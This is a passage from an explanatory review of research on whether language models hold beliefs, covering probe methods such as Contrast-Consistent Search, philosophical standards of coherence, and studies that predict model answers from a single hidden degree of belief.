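- **Unbalanced examples.** The methods had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
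- **Questions with no factual answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

Some predicted failures did not occur. To the researchers' surprise, CCS worked as well as usual, or better, when all the mathematics solutions in its training set were wrong. But no method was reliable across all the challenges. These failures are also easy to miss, because people would use such methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

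### Does a believer have to be coherent?

Whether a consistent model has beliefs at all depends partly on what a belief is. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treated coherence as a precondition for having any beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, draw on that tradition to set four conditions for calling a representation inside a model belief-like:

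- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** it roughly follows logic and probability, survives rewording and extends to combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Each condition is a matter of degree. One reason given for requiring coherence is that, without it, we could not say what the model believes. For example, if a representation marked "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, neither mark would establish whether the model believes seven is larger.

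Herrmann and Levinstein think that coherence alone is too weak a test, and they give Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) as an example. CCS looks for a feature that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely, but a feature that tracks what most Westerners believe would usually do this too. Accuracy alone is not enough either. Earlier probes, trained on correct labels, were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the dataset included negated sentences. Researchers therefore also have to test whether the model uses the representation, for example by altering it and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

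Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions to large models. Probes separated true from false statements well, and changing activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data also worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, but Mendozza and Søgaard still conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, so they do not require high coherence for belief.

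Other definitions of belief look only at behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition similar to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, under which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. This definition makes consistency close to sufficient for belief. The paper warns that consistent answers to direct questions may not carry over to other situations. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, also uses agreement between answers to related questions to establish what a model believes. Larger models pass its checks more often. The paper takes this as support for attributing beliefs to them, though greater accuracy alone could explain it.

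A common reply to the demand for perfect coherence is that people aren't perfectly coherent either. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this but say that human beliefs are coherent *enough* for the concept of belief to be useful. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats lapses in coherence as something to study, not as a reason to stop talking about beliefs. The reply doesn't specify how much incoherence is too much.

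In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offer a way to measure this. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets.

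Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

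This approach can find a belief behind answers that contradict each other. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet that gains two points if it happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above a third. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Yet their answers to both rose and fell with the same hidden number, so their answers partly tracked which cases were more likely, though without a stable numerical scale. Smolin and Wilder point out that people show similar effects, and that refusing a bet may just reflect caution.

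Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that capable models use one representation in many answers, as the argument for understanding assumes. But that representation could be a shortcut. If a model judged the risk of kidney disease only by a patient's age, one number would predict all 16 of its answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

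In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) also found that language models' choices were systematic. They asked language models to choose between two profiles with graded attributes, and a simple model fitted to earlier choices predicted later ones well. They separately examine whether a language model knows its own reasons by comparing the attribute it says mattered most with the one that best explains its choice.

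It is also unclear whether the beliefs belong to a model or to a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two contradictory answers from separate requests may therefore each fit the reasoning that led to them. The model has contradicted itself if the beliefs belong to it, but if they belong to the conversation, the answers are more like those of two people who reached different conclusions from the same evidence.
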